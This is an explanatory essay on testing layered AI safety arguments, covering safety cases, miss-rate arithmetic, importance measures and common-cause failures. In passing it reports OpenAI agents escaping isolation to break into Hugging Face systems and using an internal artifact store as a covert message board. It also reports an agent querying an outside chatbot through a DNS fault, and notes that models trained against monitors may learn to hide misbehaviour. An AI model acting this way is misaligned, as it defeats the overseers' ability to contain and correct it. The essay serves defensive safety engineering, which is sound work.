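# Choosing which trials to run against a layered AI safety argument

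## What does a layered AI safety argument assume about how its layers combine?

A layered AI safety argument is a case that an AI system is safe enough because harm would require several safeguards, called layers, to fail on the same occasion. Layers include training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier (a separate program that screens requests and answers for signs of danger), a sandbox that cuts the model off from the internet and other machines, and a person who reviews what the model has done. The idea of layering safeguards comes from military planning, where it is called defence in depth.

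Developers make layered arguments because they do not trust any single layer to keep the system safe on its own. They rely on several imperfect layers and on a belief about how the imperfections combine. That belief is harder to check than any one layer because it concerns what happens when several layers fail at once.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Engineers usually present such arguments as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulator sets a goal, and the people who build or run the plant choose how to meet it and argue that they have done so. The offshore oil and rail industries adopted safety cases after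 their own disasters in the late 1980s.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in one sketch, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. The evidence includes test results and expert reports, and the arguments connect the evidence to the objectives. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

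Safety cases have critics, and even Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that they can become mere paperwork. A review highlighted this danger after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. AI developers are also still some way from the standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Yet *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job that runs a model as an agent, meaning a program that takes actions by itself. The documents called safety cases probably vary considerably in rigour.

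A defeater is a specific reason to think that some part of a safety case fails. It can apply to a claim or to the inference from one claim to the next. For example, a developer might put a classifier's failure rate at 5%, and a reviewer might find that the test set contained only English, which casts doubt on the claim. In another case, the figures for every layer might be right, and the developer might conclude from them that the layers almost never fail together. If a reviewer then discovers that two of the layers run on the same server, that inference no longer holds, even though the figures are still correct.

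*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes searching for such faults part of the method at Google DeepMind. The developer writes out in detail why a set of safeguards should be sufficient, identifies the assumptions the argument depends on, and then stress-tests them. From here on, "trial" means any test, measurement, drill or audit whose result could count against the argument.

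### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a layered scheme that covers a model from training to public release and relies on alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains the four layers. Alignment means getting the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing provides security and isolation by limiting the files, tools and networks that the model can access. Blocking safeguards check users' requests and the model's actions, and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring means looking for abnormal behaviour, investigating it and intervening where necessary. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can step in.

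OpenAI argues against relying on fewer layers. It holds that, given the current state of research, alignment alone cannot prevent harm. Isolation alone has already failed. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

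The mix of layers changes as a model moves towards release. During training, when nobody knows how well aligned the model is, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, investigators also review past use for signs of abuse. OpenAI therefore needs at least three layered arguments, one for each stage, and evidence for one does not automatically apply to the next.

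The count of four layers depends on how the safeguards are grouped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company described three safeguards: monitoring, alignment and security. Isolation during research itself consists of three barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster of machines. A safety case has to define what counts as a layer before anyone can calculate with the layers.

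### The multiplication argument

OpenAI's claim, as 日本時事新聞 summarizes it, is qualitative. A safety case with a numerical objective needs a number, and the simplest way to get one is to multiply the layers' failure probabilities.

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts it fails to stop. An attempt may come from a user seeking the model's help with something destructive, or from the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. The joint miss rate of a group of layers is the share of harmful attempts that every layer in the group fails to stop. If the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make misses by the others more or less likely, the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates.

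An invented system has three layers, A, B and C, which miss 10%, 5% and 2% of harmful attempts respectively. The safety claim holds if the joint miss rate is at most 0.001. Of a million harmful attempts, A lets through 100,000, B lets through 5% of those, which leaves 5,000, and C lets through 2% of the 5,000, which leaves 100. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed maximum.

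The result is attractive because it doesn't require any of the three layers to be especially good. A team can estimate a miss rate of 2% from a few hundred attempts, whereas a miss rate of one in ten thousand produces, on average, only one failure in ten thousand attempts. Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives a low combined rate that would take far more attempts to measure directly.

The weak point shows up once the calculation is in its general form. For any three layers, whether or not they are independent,

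joint miss rate = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed).

The multiplication argument replaces the two conditional rates with the ordinary ones. It assumes that B misses 5% of the attempts that got past A, the same share as for attempts in general. But the attempts that got past A are not a random sample, and they may be the clever ones. Suppose that C misses 2% of all attempts but half of those that got past A and B. Each layer's own figure is still correct, but the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which makes the safety claim false. On their own, the three figures allow any joint miss rate from zero (if no attempt gets past all three layers) to 0.02, which is the miss rate of the best layer and twenty times the limit.

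To turn a correct joint miss rate into the kind of risk that Buhl and colleagues use in their sample objective, a developer also needs to know how many harmful attempts to expect in a year and how much damage a successful one does. Shah and colleagues say that testers can already measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but concede that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

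### The composition assumptions

A composition assumption is a premise about how layers work together. The 0.0001 figure depends on five such assumptions, illustrated here with the invented system.

1. Failures are independent. If A and B both learned from the same collection of known attacks, an attack that is missing from the collection will probably get past both.
2. Every harmful path passes through every layer. If employees can reach the model through an internal tool that does not include B, attempts through that tool face only A and C.
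3. No layer weakens another. If A rewrites suspicious requests in milder words before it passes them on, B may no longer recognise them.
4. Miss rates measured in testing hold in deployment and against an opponent who adapts. If B handles English well and other languages badly, an attacker who notices will stop writing in English.
5. An alarm leads to action in time. If C flags a theft of data within seconds and the engineer on duty reads the alert an hour later, C has detected the theft without stopping it.

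A trial of B alone, with A and C switched off, can refute a premise about that single layer, such as "B misses 5% of the attempts in the test set." The composition assumptions can all be false even when every premise of that kind is true. The assumption about deployment and adaptation is a borderline case, since a layer's performance can also drift when it works alone. It belongs on the list because the product is correct only if all three rates hold at the same time, in the assembled system, against someone trying to beat all three layers together.

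All five assumptions matter in practice, and events in 2026 illustrate several of them. Layers are not independent if they share a common cause, a single condition that makes them fail together. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all draw on one power supply. Something similar happened in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart from one another and away from the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, the agents wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service that stored software components, and used it as a message board. They also reached the internet through it, so two separations that had looked distinct failed through the same service. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI has since removed shared services it considered vulnerable. How strongly the failures of real layers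 correlate has to be measured.

The same incident bears on the assumption about paths. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that evaluators could see the full extent of their cyber abilities. This was done for a good reason, since evaluators learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to. But the harm came from that evaluation, which a safety case written for the fully guarded product would not have covered.

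Interference between layers is easy to overlook because each layer may appear to improve. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdicts as a training signal. If training punishes a model whenever the monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The alignment layer then seems to improve because fewer violations are recorded, while the monitoring layer can no longer detect the bad behaviour. OpenAI's practice suggests a similar concern, since it assesses how easy a model is to monitor both during training and before release. A model that states its intention to cheat in its visible reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

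Adaptive opponents threaten the argument most broadly because they can undermine the layers' independence as well as their measured rates. Unlike a fixed set of test attacks, an intelligent opponent can probe every layer and shape an attack to fit the weakest point of each, as OscarD points out. This amounts to searching for the attempts that A, B and C all miss. Shah and colleagues add that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the developer's red team, the people who attack the system to find its faults. They compensate by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or loosened thresholds. This is a sensible correction, but nobody can say exactly how much extra effort a given advantage makes up for.

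OscarD concludes that one very strong layer can be preferable to many weak ones when the opponent is capable enough. A commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers see no trade-off here, because no barrier is fully effective and one should therefore have several. OscarD replied that limited budgets force a developer to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. The arithmetic supports both positions. An additional layer cannot raise the joint miss rate unless it weakens another layer or takes resources away from it, but it may lower the joint rate by far less than multiplying by its own miss rate would suggest.

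Alarms need separate treatment from filters. A stack of filters stops a harm if any one filter works, but a monitoring system is usually a chain of steps. If each step sees only what the previous one passes on, one failure is enough to let the harm through. OpenAI's system, for example, begins with probes that read patterns in the model's internal activity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should intervene. Business Today calls these stages layers as well.

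Suppose, again with invented figures, that a probe, a reviewer model and a human responder each miss 5% of the cases that reach them. The chain catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases and misses about 14%. Multiplying the miss rates, as if the three were independent filters, would give 0.0125%, which is more than a thousand times too low.

How quickly people stop a problem matters as much as whether they detect it. On 20 September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs used a fault in the settings for DNS, which translates internet names into addresses, to ask an outside chatbot questions. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes after that. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours later, according to 日本時事新聞. In August, Help Net Security had reported that OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they could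 not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule covered the September run, the stop took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

The company has since introduced a central switch, Control Room, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds. Raj makes clear that the 35 seconds start at the instruction to stop, so they exclude the time people need to decide. The relevant interval in a safety case runs from the first harmful act to the last moment when people can still prevent its effects.

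### Why developers have to choose among trials

To test every composition assumption directly, a team would have to test layers in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With *n* layers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 groups of two or more. The order of the layers can also matter, because one layer can change what the next one receives, and there are *n* factorial possible orders.

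| Layers | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 24 |
| 8 | 28 | 247 | 40,320 |

The last column is useful while the developer is still choosing the order of the layers, but it overstates the work for a finished system, which has only one order. The other columns understate the work because each group of layers may behave differently at each stage of release, for each kind of attack and with each new model. Even for a single model, four layers, three stages and ten kinds of attack make 330 trials (11 groups × 3 stages × 10 kinds of attack).

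Expert testers seem to be in short supply, judging from the arrangements developers make with them. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from within the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists a separate focus for each. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, which is six person-months per claim. This evidence is indirect, because the size of the team may reflect how much access OpenAI was willing to give as well as how many experts Apollo could spare. But if testing one group of layers took as much work as assessing one of Apollo's claims, which is only a guess, the same six people would need eleven months to test the eleven groups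 in a four-layer system, for one stage of one model.

Trials also take developers' time. In August OpenAI held off on its largest planned training run while it did smaller runs and evaluations, partly to validate its safeguards. Few companies will wait like that to test every pair of layers, and a model may be obsolete before the last trial ends. Developers will have to decide whether to train or release a model before most of the possible trials have been run.

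## Which assumption carries the most weight?

A team with time for only a few trials will often start with the weakest link. In a layered safety argument, this can mean the layer with the highest miss rate, the premise with the least evidence, or the premise whose failure would most weaken the conclusion. A team that confuses these may use its trials to test an assumption that could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

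### Three candidates for the weakest link

In the invented system, layers A, B and C miss 10%, 5% and 2% of harmful attempts. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.0001, and the safety claim allows 0.001. Suppose the team has tested A and C on several thousand attempts each, but B on only 60, of which B missed three.

Losing C would do the most damage, even though it is the best layer and the team has tested it well. A and B alone would let through 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of attempts, five times the limit. A has the highest miss rate, but if it stopped working altogether, B and C would hold the joint miss rate to 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which is exactly the limit. B's miss rate has the least evidence behind it, since three misses in 60 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Even at 14%, the joint miss rate would be only 0.00028, and B would have to miss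 more than half of all attempts to break the claim.

The weight of an assumption is how much the argument's conclusion would change if the assumption were false, and its doubt is the probability that it is false. The figure for B has a lot of doubt but little weight. The assumption that C works at all has more weight, though perhaps very little doubt. A good target for a trial has some weight and some doubt. Weight is easier to work out in advance because it follows from the argument's structure and some rough estimates.

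### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with pumps and valves, and they rank components using several formulas called importance measures. *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines the main ones. Three of them matter here. In each, Q is the joint miss rate.

- **Birnbaum importance**, which dates from 1969, is the rate at which Q changes as one layer's miss rate changes and the others stay fixed. It equals Q if the layer misses everything, minus Q if the layer misses nothing.
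- **Risk achievement worth** is Q if the layer misses everything, divided by the present Q.
- **Fussell-Vesely importance** uses the idea of a minimal cut set, a smallest group of components whose joint failure is enough to make the system fail. It is the probability, given that the system has failed, that at least one minimal cut set containing the component has failed.

| Layer | Miss rate | Joint miss rate without the layer | Birnbaum | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely |
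|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 2% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 | 1 |

The Birnbaum column repeats the one before it because a layer that missed nothing would bring Q to zero. C, the strongest layer, ranks first on both Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth, so the argument depends most on it. Fussell-Vesely importance does not rank the layers, because every harm that gets through has got past A, B and C, which together form the system's only minimal cut set.

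Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025) distinguishes risk-significant components, whose failure contributes significantly to the system's risk, from safety-significant ones, which play an important role in preventing the undesired outcome. This distinction helps to explain the disagreement. The three layers contribute equally to the failures that remain, but C prevents more failures than A does.

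The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link applies to a series structure, which fails if any one component fails. Rausand shows that the least reliable component in such a structure has the highest Birnbaum importance. In a parallel structure, which works as long as one component works, the most reliable component has the highest importance. A stack of filters is parallel, even though attempts pass through the filters one after another. A monitoring chain is a series structure. Suppose that a probe and a reviewer model each miss 5% of the cases that reach them and a human responder misses 20%, so that the chain catches 72%. A perfect probe would raise that to 76%, and a perfect responder would raise it to 90%. A team therefore has to establish whether its safeguards work as filters or as steps in a chain before it ranks anything.

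The ranking also depends on what kind of error the team fears. Putting C first makes sense if a layer might fail completely, for example because an attacker finds a universal way around it. If the team instead fears that an estimate is off by some factor, the three layers rank equally, since doubling any of the miss rates doubles the joint miss rate. Rausand finds the same equality in criticality importance, which is a component's Birnbaum importance multiplied by its own failure probability and divided by the system's failure probability.

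Analysts also have to match the measure to the decision. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, recommended risk achievement worth for choosing which features to keep reliable. For choosing which features to improve, they defined risk reduction worth, the factor by which the risk would fall if the feature were perfect. A trial is closer to the first purpose, because it checks that a safeguard works as well as assumed in the argument. Rausand suggests a similar use for Birnbaum importance. An analyst ranks the components using rough estimates, then spends most of the time getting good data on those at the top. More data on a component with a very low score may be wasted effort.

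The scores are less objective than they look. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the US nuclear regulator, notes that analysts choose the cut-off values and that nobody knows how those choices relate to the risk of an accident. In one scheme it cites, a component counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 100. All three invented layers exceed the first cut-off, but none exceeds the second.

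The committee's other warning, which matters more for layered arguments, is that engineers usually compute importance for single components, but a group can be significant even if none of its members is. Losing A and B together would raise the joint miss rate to 0.02, and losing B and C would raise it to 0.10, a hundred times the limit.

### How a common cause sets a floor

Rausand notes that the basic definition of Birnbaum importance doesn't work when components can fail from a common cause, because it treats the system's reliability as a function only of each component's separate reliability. The usual remedy is to add the common cause to the model as a separate event.

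Let g be the probability that, on a given attempt, some common cause defeats all the layers. On the remaining attempts the layers fail independently. Then

joint miss rate = g + (1 − g) × (A's miss rate × B's miss rate × C's miss rate).

With the invented figures, this is g + (1 − g) × 0.0001, which passes 0.001 when g is slightly more than 0.0009, so a common cause that affects just over 0.09% of attempts is enough to break the claim. The common cause has a Birnbaum importance of 0.9999, two hundred times that of C.

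Fussell-Vesely importance also becomes informative once the model includes the common cause. If g is 0.0005, the joint miss rate is about 0.0006 and the claim still holds. The common cause is a minimal cut set by itself and accounts for about 83% of the joint misses, so each layer's score drops from 1 to about 0.17.

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a July preprint that proposes a control system for generative AI, proves the general result for any number of layers. As the product of the separate miss rates approaches zero, the bound on the joint miss rate approaches g. If g exceeds the target, therefore, neither adding layers nor improving them can certify that target. With g at 0.0011, the three invented layers have a joint miss rate of 0.0012. A fourth layer that missed only 1% of attempts would lower it to 0.0011, and ten more would leave it there.

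The result depends on the worst-case assumption that every layer misses whenever the common cause is present. If the layers still stopped half of the affected attempts, the claim would hold with a common cause in up to 0.18% of attempts. An argument that cannot rule out a larger g cannot certify the target, although the real system may still meet it.

Milder dependence can also break the claim. Eslamimehr gives an exact formula for two layers whose failures have correlation ρ:

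P(both miss) = ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂)),

where ε₁ and ε₂ are their miss rates. For B and C, independence gives 0.001. A correlation of only 0.1 gives 0.004, four times as much. If A remains independent of both, the safety claim fails once the correlation between B and C passes about 0.3.

Some designers of layered systems are more optimistic. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and argues that each additional layer makes a successful attack exponentially less likely. Even after accounting for correlation, Patil expects layering to cut successful attacks by one to two orders of magnitude compared with a single layer. That reduction is compatible with a floor. Cutting C's miss rate of 2% by one order of magnitude gives 0.002, and cutting it by two gives 0.0002. The limit of 0.001 lies between them, so the estimate is too broad to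 settle the invented case.

Patil's remedy is to take the layers from different fields, such as formal verification and aviation safety, so that they share fewer weaknesses. Eslamimehr also recommends diversity. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, draw on long experience with safety-critical software. They have little doubt that diversity makes a system more reliable, but find it very difficult to say by how much. A developer may therefore build a safer system by diversifying its layers but still be unable to claim a much lower probability of failure.

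### The beta factor and the independence rule

An estimate of g could come from the beta factor, the most common approach in industry, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define this factor, β, as the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If a component fails at a total rate λ, the common-cause part is βλ and the independent part is (1 − β)λ. Like Eslamimehr's bound, the model assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail.

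The original model was for identical components. For unlike ones, Rausand and Lundteigen describe using the geometric mean of their failure rates, which is 4.6% for A, B and C. With that mean, the safety claim fails if β is more than about 2%. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals, such as valves. If β were 10%, the invented system would have a joint miss rate of about 0.0047. The geometric mean can mislead when failure rates differ widely, so it is useful to check against C alone. A common cause of failure in 0.09% of attempts would account for 4.5% of C's misses.

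These ranges come from physical equipment and are weak evidence about classifiers. Even for such equipment, critics call the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary and some of its questions ambiguous. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) note in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that most common-cause models rely on operational data. They adapt the method to software by examining features that could make redundant programs fail together. A value of β borrowed from valves can show that the invented claim is fragile, but an AI developer would need measurements of its own layers to support a number.

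The checklists are more useful as guides to where a common cause might be. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, the shared property that exposed other items to the same cause. Typical coupling factors are a shared design, software, staff, procedures or location. Eslamimehr's list for AI layers covers training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure. For example, if B and C are fine-tuned copies of one base model, an odd phrasing that B misreads may be the root cause of a failure, and the shared base model is the coupling factor that makes C misread it too.

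Analysts model each shared cause they can identify, such as a power supply or a server, and use the beta factor to cover the rest. In plant models, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses the term "common cause failure" only for potentially significant dependencies whose mechanisms the model does not represent explicitly. An AI developer that knows all its monitors run on the same server should therefore model the server directly.

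Layers of protection analysis, which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s, is stricter. Analysts estimate how often a dangerous event starts and multiply by each safeguard's probability of failing on demand. A safeguard counts as an independent protection layer only if it is independent of the other layers and someone can validate that it works. In the invented system, this rule would stop a developer from counting B and C separately if they shared a base model. Counting only the better of the two would make the joint miss rate 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the claim would fail. Merging A with either of the others would leave the rate at 0.001. If the team can test only one pair for independence, it should probably test the two strongest layers.

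The same arithmetic gives each assumption a breaking point, the value at which it alone pushes the joint miss rate past 0.001.

| Assumption | The claim fails if |
|---|---|
| A misses 10% of attempts | it cannot fail through A alone |
| B misses 5% of attempts | B misses more than 50% |
| C misses 2% of attempts | C misses more than 20% |
| B and C fail independently | their correlation exceeds about 0.3 |
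| Every attempt passes through B | more than 47% of attempts avoid B |
| Every attempt passes through C | more than 18% of attempts avoid C |
| Nothing defeats or avoids all three layers | this happens in more than 0.09% of attempts |

The two percentages for attempts that avoid a single layer are less reassuring than they look, because attackers choose their route. Once they find an internal tool that omits C, they may send nearly all of their attempts through it.

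### When the premises form a chain

The calculations so far concern how often harm gets past the layers. A decision-maker also needs to know how far to trust those calculations. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this trust to confidence in a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from any probability in the forecast.

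Barrett and colleagues examined part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part claims that the developer will detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To meet that deadline, monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer must shut the model down within one more. Four further premises justify the steps of the reasoning, and the claim needs all seven.

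Barrett and colleagues combined the parts in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidences and assumes that the premises are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that each premise is false and subtracts the total from one, which gives a lower bound on overall confidence. With illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three main claims, and some doubt about the other premises, the product method gave about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven parts deserve equal confidence, each needs about 99.3% under either method. They expect this to be very hard, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

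Confidence in the five composition assumptions multiplies in the same way. If a team needs all five and is 90% confident in each, its confidence in the whole argument is 0.9⁵, or 59%, before it considers the miss rates.

Premises that are all necessary form a series structure, so here the weakest link matters most. With confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% and no other premises, the product is 43%. A trial that established the 60% premise would raise it to 72%, whereas establishing the 90% premise would raise it only to 48%. A team could have good reason to examine both its strongest layer, which matters most for how much harm gets through, and its least certain premise, which matters most for whether anyone should believe the estimate.

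An important limit of the rule is that it treats every premise as if the conclusion fails whenever that premise is false. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their methods give all supporting claims equal importance. The claim that B misses 5% of attempts is almost certainly false if it means exactly 5%, but the argument only requires B to miss no more than half. Three misses in sixty attempts support that very strongly, so a team can gain confidence without any new trial by restating each premise at its breaking point. The premise that no common cause defeats all the layers gains little from being restated, since its breaking point is only 0.09%.

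Alternative supports have the opposite effect. If either of two independent lines of evidence could establish a premise, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong, both are wrong only 4% of the time. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a case might improve in this way if the supports rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. But lines of evidence can also share a common cause of error. If half of each line's 20% comes from the same flaw, such as a shared collection of test attacks, the chance that both are wrong rises from 4% to about 11%.

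Dependence is less harmful among premises that are all needed. If they tend to be true together, for instance because one competent team is responsible for both monitoring and shutdown, the product understates the probability that they all hold. The method also penalises thoroughness, because each additional uncertain premise lowers the total. A careful case that states ten assumptions can score worse than a vague one that states three. A low total is therefore weak evidence that a safety case is bad. The numbers are more useful for comparing premises within one case.

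### Premises missing from the model

The most serious objection to all these rankings is that a premise missing from the model gets no weight. C ranked first in the first table above because the table listed only layers, and the scores gave no indication that a more important premise was missing. Once the model included a common cause, that cause's Birnbaum importance was two hundred times C's.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that an incomplete risk assessment distorts importance measures. Its examples of what analysts leave out include fires, human performance and periods when the reactor is shut down. An AI safety case would have a similar gap if it left out the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident.

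Experience in aviation suggests that omissions of this kind can matter more than errors in the parts that engineers check. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures that did occur to the earlier step of checking that the requirements covered the hazards. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. AI is in a worse position, because aviation has slow and expensive verification methods that work, while Bloomfield and Rushby consider verification difficult for systems that learn. AI developers should probably expect problems with their stated premises as well as with those they omitted.

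One reply is to bring in people whose job is to find what the team that built the case overlooked. Barrett and colleagues recommend several rounds of challenge. The team first attacks its own case, for instance with a pre-mortem, in which members suppose that the case has failed and look for the most likely reason. Colleagues who did not build the case then challenge it, followed by outside reviewers. As in a courtroom, opposing biases partly correct each other. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. A person involved said this was partly because the reviewers were not biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

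Reviewers can also search for omitted paths systematically. They can use the list of coupling factors to check what any two layers share. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for cyber misuse adds dependencies on surrounding infrastructure and assumptions that conflict between safety cases. Some nuclear operators don't use importance measures and start instead from success paths, the combinations of equipment sufficient to prevent an accident. In the invented system, B and C are the only pair that can hold the joint miss rate to 0.001 without the third layer, which is another reason to test whether they are independent. Success paths still come from a model, though, and neither a checklist nor an outside reviewer can establish that the list of premises is complete.

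For the premises that do appear in the model, the committee advised giving decision-makers sensitivity analyses and the results of alternative methods. In practice, this means using ranges instead of single estimates. B missed three of 60 attempts, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 14%. At 1%, B would be the strongest layer and losing it would do more damage than losing C, so the order of the layers is uncertain. The common cause ranks first across the whole range, since the largest g at which the claim still holds varies only between about 0.07% and 0.10%. A team could reasonably start looking for common causes before it knows whether B or C is the better layer.

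## How often do layers fail together?

A layered safety argument relies heavily on its layers failing independently. Real layers probably never do so exactly, so a team choosing its trials also needs to know how far they might depart from independence. In the invented system, the safety claim survives a mild correlation between layers B and C but fails once the correlation passes about 0.3. Two bodies of evidence suggest what to expect before any trial. Software engineers began counting coincident failures in the 1980s, and a study from October 2026 counted them among checks on AI agents.

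### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is a way to protect software against its own faults. Several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on each input, and a voting program takes the majority answer. Like a stack of safeguards, the method relies on the versions not failing on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

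Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, one specification for a simple anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any textbook but were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that the acceptance test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

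The programs were individually very reliable: six never failed, and the worst gave the right answer in more than 99% of cases. If their failures were independent, we would expect two or more programs to fail together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

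About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of a computer. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. A shared education doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since the common faults all involved programs from both universities. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

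*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to supporters of N-version programming who disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson had already acknowledged in the original paper that the result came from one application and that the programs were much shorter than most real-time software. They did not conclude that the method was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that voting systems made from three of the 27 versions were, on average, about ten times more reliable than single versions. Some of these three-version systems were still less reliable than some of the single versions. Other controlled experiments also found that several versions did better on average than one. Redundancy therefore helps, but a developer who multiplies failure rates will probably overstate how much.

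### Why separate layers miss the same inputs

Versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers never communicate and the versions share no components. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves this with a model in which inputs differ in difficulty. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a version picked at random from all those programmers might have written fails on x. For a safeguard, it would be the probability that a layer built in a certain way misses a particular harmful attempt.

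Suppose a developer picks two versions separately. On a given input x, the first fails with probability θ(x) and so does the second, whatever the first one did. Both fail with probability θ(x)². So the failures are independent for any single input. But nobody knows which input will come next, and the joint failure rate is an average over all of them:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

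Multiplication gives the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. Multiplication is therefore correct only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

For example, imagine two layers that each miss 19% of attempts in the harder half and 1% in the easier half. Each layer misses 10% overall, so multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.01. The true rate is 0.5 × 0.19² + 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.0181. The difference of 0.0081 is the variance of the miss rate, since the rate in each half is 0.09 away from the average. The harder half accounts for 95% of the first layer's misses, so the second layer misses 18.1% of the attempts that reach it instead of 10%.

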